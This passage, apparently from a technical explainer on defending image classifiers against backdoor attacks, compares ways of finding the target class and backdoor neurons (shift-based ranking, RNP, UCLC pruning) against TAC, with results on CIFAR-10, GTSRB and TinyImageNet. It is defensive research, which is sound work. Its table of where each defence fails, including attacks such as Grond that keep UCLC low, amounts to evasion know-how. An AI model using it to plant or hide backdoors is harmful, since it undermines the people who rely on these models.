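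The defender also has to find the target class. The method calculates a shift for every class and looks for one that is unusually short. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the target class's shift was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the average over classes, while the next shortest was at most 0.55 standard deviations below that average. In a benign network, the shortest shift was 1.48 standard deviations below average. With a threshold of 2 standard deviations, the method identified the target class in all six attacks.

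This test assumes there is only one target class. If two of ten classes had equally short shifts, neither could be more than 2 standard deviations below the average, so the test would flag neither. *Robust Backdoor Removal* leaves networks with several target classes to future work.

### How well the earlier methods agree with TAC

*Robust Backdoor Removal* also measured top-K overlap in the final representation between the true TAC ranking and the rankings from its own shift and from earlier methods for finding backdoor neurons. Its shift had consistently high overlap at small K on all three datasets tested. Among the earlier methods, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), which also begins with clean unlearning, was the most stable, but its overlap at small K was low on TinyImageNet.

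This comparison is the best evidence that the earlier substitutes agree poorly with TAC, but it favors the new method in two ways. It covers only the final representation, the one layer the new method was designed for, whereas UCLC pruning works in every convolutional layer. It also uses the signed definition of TAC, so a method gets no credit for finding channels whose increases and decreases in activation cancel out.

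The same paper's results also show how little overlap can reveal about removal:

| Dataset | RNP's overlap with TAC at small K | Average attack success after RNP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | High | 62.65% |
| GTSRB | High | 14.45% |
| TinyImageNet | Low | 11.24% |

The attack survived most often on CIFAR-10, where the overlap was high, and least often on TinyImageNet, where the overlap was low. Ranking by the shift follows the same pattern. Pruning by this ranking left a success rate of 46.02% on CIFAR-10 despite the ranking's high overlap. UCLC pruning left a lower rate of 29.33% but reduced clean accuracy much more.

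Retraining with the shift worked far better, but that doesn't prove the shift is accurate either. When *Robust Backdoor Removal* used the shift for a randomly chosen class at each training step, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was still only 4.73%, compared with 2.43% when it always used the target class's shift. The paper suggests that choosing randomly works because the choice is sometimes the target class.

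### Data requirements and failures

Only UCLC works without images. The other three need clean images, and so does the earlier score that compares activations on those images with the constants stored in batch normalization. A defender cannot compute the TAC-UCLC Product, because its TAC factor requires the real trigger.

| Substitute | Data needed besides the network | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
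| Gap under a reversed trigger | Clean images (Wang and colleagues used the training set but suggest that a small sample is enough) | Trojan backdoors, large or multiple triggers, triggers limited to certain classes, warping |
| UCLC | None | Channels sensitive to changes other than the trigger, attacks such as Grond that keep UCLC low, unsuitable thresholds |
| Neuron weight change | Labeled clean images, 5% of the dataset in the original work | Neurons that also serve clean classification |
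| Smallest sufficient shift | Clean images, usually 5% of the training set | Earlier layers, several target classes, channels with large gaps but little effect on the class scores |

The amount of clean data can greatly affect clean accuracy. With 1% of the traffic-sign training set instead of 5%, retraining with the smallest shift still stopped every attack, but average clean accuracy fell from 93.94% to 70.17%.
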